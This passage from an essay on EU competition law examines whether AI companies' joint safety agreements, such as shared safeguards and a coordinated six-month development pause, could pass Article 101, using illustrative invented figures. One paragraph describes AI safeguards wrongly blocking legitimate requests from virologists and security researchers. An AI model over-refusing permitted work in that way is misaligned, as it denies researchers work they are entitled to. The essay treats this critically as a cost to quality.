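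Quality is the more difficult part. Suppose the safeguards wrongly block 1% of all legitimate requests. Most customers would hardly notice, but if the blocked requests come mainly from virologists and security researchers, the safeguards might block half of their requests. An authority could treat these customers as a separate market in which quality has fallen a lot. The companies could reduce the problem by giving verified researchers less restricted access.

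An agreed minimum safety standard can also become the most that companies do. Hua and Belfield call responsible development an essential competitive parameter for AI companies, and use this to explain why cooperation is feasible despite fierce rivalry. But this also calls for caution, because companies that agree on safety are agreeing on something they compete over, so they should not tell each other how far they plan to exceed the minimum.

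If the safeguards make the models noticeably worse, the companies need an exemption, which requires that buyers receive enough of the benefit. This makes an exemption easier to get for safeguards that improve everyday reliability than for those against the dangers that worry safety researchers most. A safeguard that stops an AI agent from deleting a customer's files helps the buyer directly. One that stops a stranger from making a virus protects everyone, but only the buyers' share of that protection counts.

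The companies would also have to prove that the agreement is indispensable. They can't promise only what the AI Act already requires of each of them, so the minimum they agree on must be substantially stricter than the Act, or reach its goals faster or more cheaply. They would need evidence that a company that adopted the safeguards alone would lose customers. Internal data on customers who left after a model became stricter would be more convincing than a survey.

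If someone outside the agreement sells an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that model instead, which reduces the agreement's benefit. The four companies may not solve this by pressing cloud providers to drop the rival model, because direct pressure on outsiders is one of the Commission's examples of a restriction by object.

### A joint delay of training or release

The fourth agreement is a promise not to train or release more capable models for six months, so that safety research can catch up. It limits production and technical development, both of which are listed in Article 101. The soft safe harbour does not cover it, because an agreement that limits output does not count as a sustainability standard.

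The companies could argue that safety is their main object, and that might be enough to put in doubt whether the delay is harmful by its nature. They would be in a better position than the car makers, who could not show that their agreement was needed for any benefit. But most green agreements reduce competition as a side effect of making a cleaner product, while this one is meant to work by reducing competition.

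Their lawyers might also cite judgments that allow restrictions inherent in pursuing a legitimate objective. But in December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a breakaway football league that this exception does not cover restrictions by object.

The legal result depends partly on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until there are adequate precautions. There are four versions:

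| Version | Felstead's view under US law | Probable result under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern | No agreement, unless companies signal their plans to each other |
| Companies sign a contract to pause | Considerable risk of automatic illegality | Restriction by object |
| Each signs with the same auditor and pauses when a rival's model fails | May work like an output limit, but courts might weigh benefits and harm | Probably still an agreement, because each relies on the others' promises |
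| The law requires a pause | No violation | No agreement to prohibit |

The auditor in the third version has a practical advantage because it can tell the companies to stop without revealing the details of the model that failed. But the companies would still be giving up the chance to overtake a rival that has run into trouble, something competition normally rewards.

Felstead also discusses OpenAI's promise, in its charter, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but assistance presumably requires the other project's consent, and Felstead thinks the promise might then become an illegal agreement to limit output. Hua and Belfield say the promise could require a company to effectively shut down, a sacrifice they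 think the extreme risks of advanced AI can justify. European law would still require proof that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.

### How much a delay would have to reduce the risk

Even a restriction by object can in principle meet the exemption conditions. The example below applies the fair share condition to the six-month delay, using invented figures.

The four companies have 100 million customers in the EU. Waiting six months for better models costs each customer €60 (€10 a month), or €6 billion in total. A disaster caused by AI would cost the EU €20,000 for each of its roughly 450 million people, or €9 trillion in total. The delay reduces the chance that this ever happens.

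| Assumed fall in the chance of a disaster | Benefit to buyers | Benefit to everyone in the EU | Cost to buyers | Passes if only buyers count? | Passes if everyone counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percentage points | €0.2 billion | €0.9 billion | €6 billion | No | No |
| 0.1 percentage points | €2 billion | €9 billion | €6 billion | No | Yes |
| 1 percentage point | €20 billion | €90 billion | €6 billion | Yes | Yes |

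Each buyer gives up €60 and has €20,000 at stake, so buyers break even under the ordinary test if the chance of a disaster falls by 60 ÷ 20,000, or 0.3 percentage points. The number of buyers makes no difference, because each additional buyer raises the total cost and the required benefit by the same amount.

Counting the benefits to everyone in the EU lowers the break-even point by a factor of 4.5, to about 0.07 percentage points. The assumptions in the table differ by a factor of 100, so the dispute about whose benefits count, which is so important for green agreements, matters less here than the evidence about risk.

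The delay could also raise the risk of a disaster by letting a less careful developer outside the agreement take the lead. Suppose six months of safety research reduce the chance of a disaster by 1 percentage point, but the outsider's lead raises it by 0.8. The net reduction of 0.2 percentage points is worth €4 billion to buyers, which is too little for the agreement to pass. If the outsider adds more than 1 percentage point, the delay makes a disaster more likely.

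The assumed size of the disaster matters just as much. If it would kill everyone, and an authority valued each life at €4 million, reducing its probability by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one in 67,000, would be enough to justify the delay. Nobody can measure such a small change, so companies could justify almost any delay by assuming a large enough disaster, and an authority could not prove them wrong.

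The other conditions would also cause problems. A government could order the delay by law, which was one of the Dutch minister's reasons for dropping the coal agreement. The requirement that some competition remain is probably the easiest to meet, at least for six months, because the companies would still compete on price and on their existing models, but an indefinite pause would be much harder to defend.

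### Why chicken welfare was easier to value

The ACM knew exactly what the Chicken of Tomorrow would change, so researchers could work out from people's choices how much they valued each improvement. The highest estimate of the welfare benefit was less than four times the lowest, and the agreement failed the test under every estimate.

An authority could survey people on what they would pay for a safer AI industry, but the answers would not show how much a six-month delay would improve safety. No disaster of the assumed size has happened, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the risk. The effect also depends on what researchers discover during the delay and what those outside the agreement do in the meantime. The effect of closing coal plants was also easier to estimate, because engineers could calculate how many kilograms of pollution would be avoided.

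People also find it hard to value very small risks. Someone might pay €50 to avoid a risk of one in 1,000 and about the same to avoid one in 100,000, although the first risk is a hundred times larger. A survey might then measure general worry about AI instead of the value of the agreement.

Much of the best evidence would come from the companies, because they run the tests and know how their unreleased models behave. But each company might have its own reason for wanting a pause, such as a delayed product. European authorities have more practice than American ones at weighing public benefits against lost competition, but no more practice at estimating risks like this one.

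A narrower agreement would be easier to assess because an authority would not need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose an independent evaluator finds that all four companies' newest models share a flaw that lets anyone take over a user's computer, and the companies agree to a three-week delay because engineers need that long to fix it. An authority could check whether the flaw exists, whether three weeks is reasonable and whether the delay ends when the fix is ready.

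### What a scheme for AI safety would have to change

To cover AI safety agreements, the CMA would have to extend its guidance beyond the environment, and the ACM would have to extend its tolerance beyond environmental damage. The Commission could write a letter under its current notice, but it would help if it clarified whether AI safety standards can use the soft safe harbour. A new scheme should probably name specific dangers, such as attacks on infrastructure. If it covered safety in general, companies would have an incentive to find a safety argument for every plan, much as they now do to find a green one.

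For joint delays, authorities would need a substitute for the comparison in euros. Felstead's proposal to amend a 1993 US law on joint research offers a possible model. The law excludes agreements that limit output. Felstead would make an exception for pauses that respond to narrowly defined dangers and that companies agree through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. This exception would suit the three-week fix much better than the general six-month delay. Its weakness is that whoever defines the danger decides when competition stops. If the companies define it, the scheme is open to the objection that Don raised in the Netherlands and Karpf in the United States. An independent evaluator would be better, ideally one that the companies do not select or pay.

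Confidentiality would need more care than in the green schemes, where the authorities publish nearly everything except business secrets. An opinion that describes an unfixed vulnerability could help attackers, so the authority could publish a short summary at once and the full reasoning after the fix. But customers and rivals can't object to an agreement that is kept secret from them. The ACM and the CMA rely mostly on what applicants tell them, which is reasonable for an agreement on pallet deposits. For an agreement to hold back new AI models, the authority should have its own technical advisers and the power to see test results.

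The answer would also have to come quickly. The three authorities' known answers took between 2 and 16 months, so a six-month delay could be over before the companies knew whether it was allowed. The Commission answered the medicine makers in two days during the pandemic, so it can move quickly when it wants the cooperation. For incidents, the Commission could approve the reporting system in advance and require the companies to contact it before they share anything outside the agreed categories. The vaccine makers' event worked in a similar way, with 24 hours' notice.

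Private claims are a bigger problem, since informal guidance can't prevent them. Hua and Belfield cite a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. It followed a Commission decision that imposed no fine, so an assurance against fines would not have helped.

Felstead's ideas would solve only part of this in Europe. The 1993 law limits damages to the actual loss for American companies that register their joint research, but European courts normally award no more than that. He also supports a full exemption for sharing information about the risks of advanced models, based on a 2015 US law on cyber threats. A European version would protect the first of the four agreements in court, though that is the one that needs it least.

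The Commission already has one tool that would bind national courts, a formal decision that Article 101 does not apply. Such a decision would suit a risky safety agreement better than a letter, if the Commission were confident enough in the evidence to issue one. The planned revision of the 2003 regulation may also be an opportunity to create a faster binding procedure. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reports that the Commission planned to propose the revision in the third quarter of 2026.

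None of this would protect the companies in an American court. A letter from the European Commission might hurt them there, because it would be written evidence of the agreement. Dutch asphalt producers can confine their agreement to one country, but AI companies usually train a model once and sell it around the world. If they delayed a release only in Europe, Europeans would wait longer and the model would be just as dangerous elsewhere.

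The companies would therefore need consistent answers from several authorities at about the same time. The US Department of Justice could give one through a business review letter, but it can also decline to state its intentions. Felstead suggests that fear of this outcome may be why no AI company had requested a letter. In her September speech, von der Leyen promised closer cooperation on AI safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries (Euronews, *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026). If that cooperation included competition authorities, the authorities could begin with incident reports, which raise the fewest legal problems and are much less useful if they aren't shared across borders.
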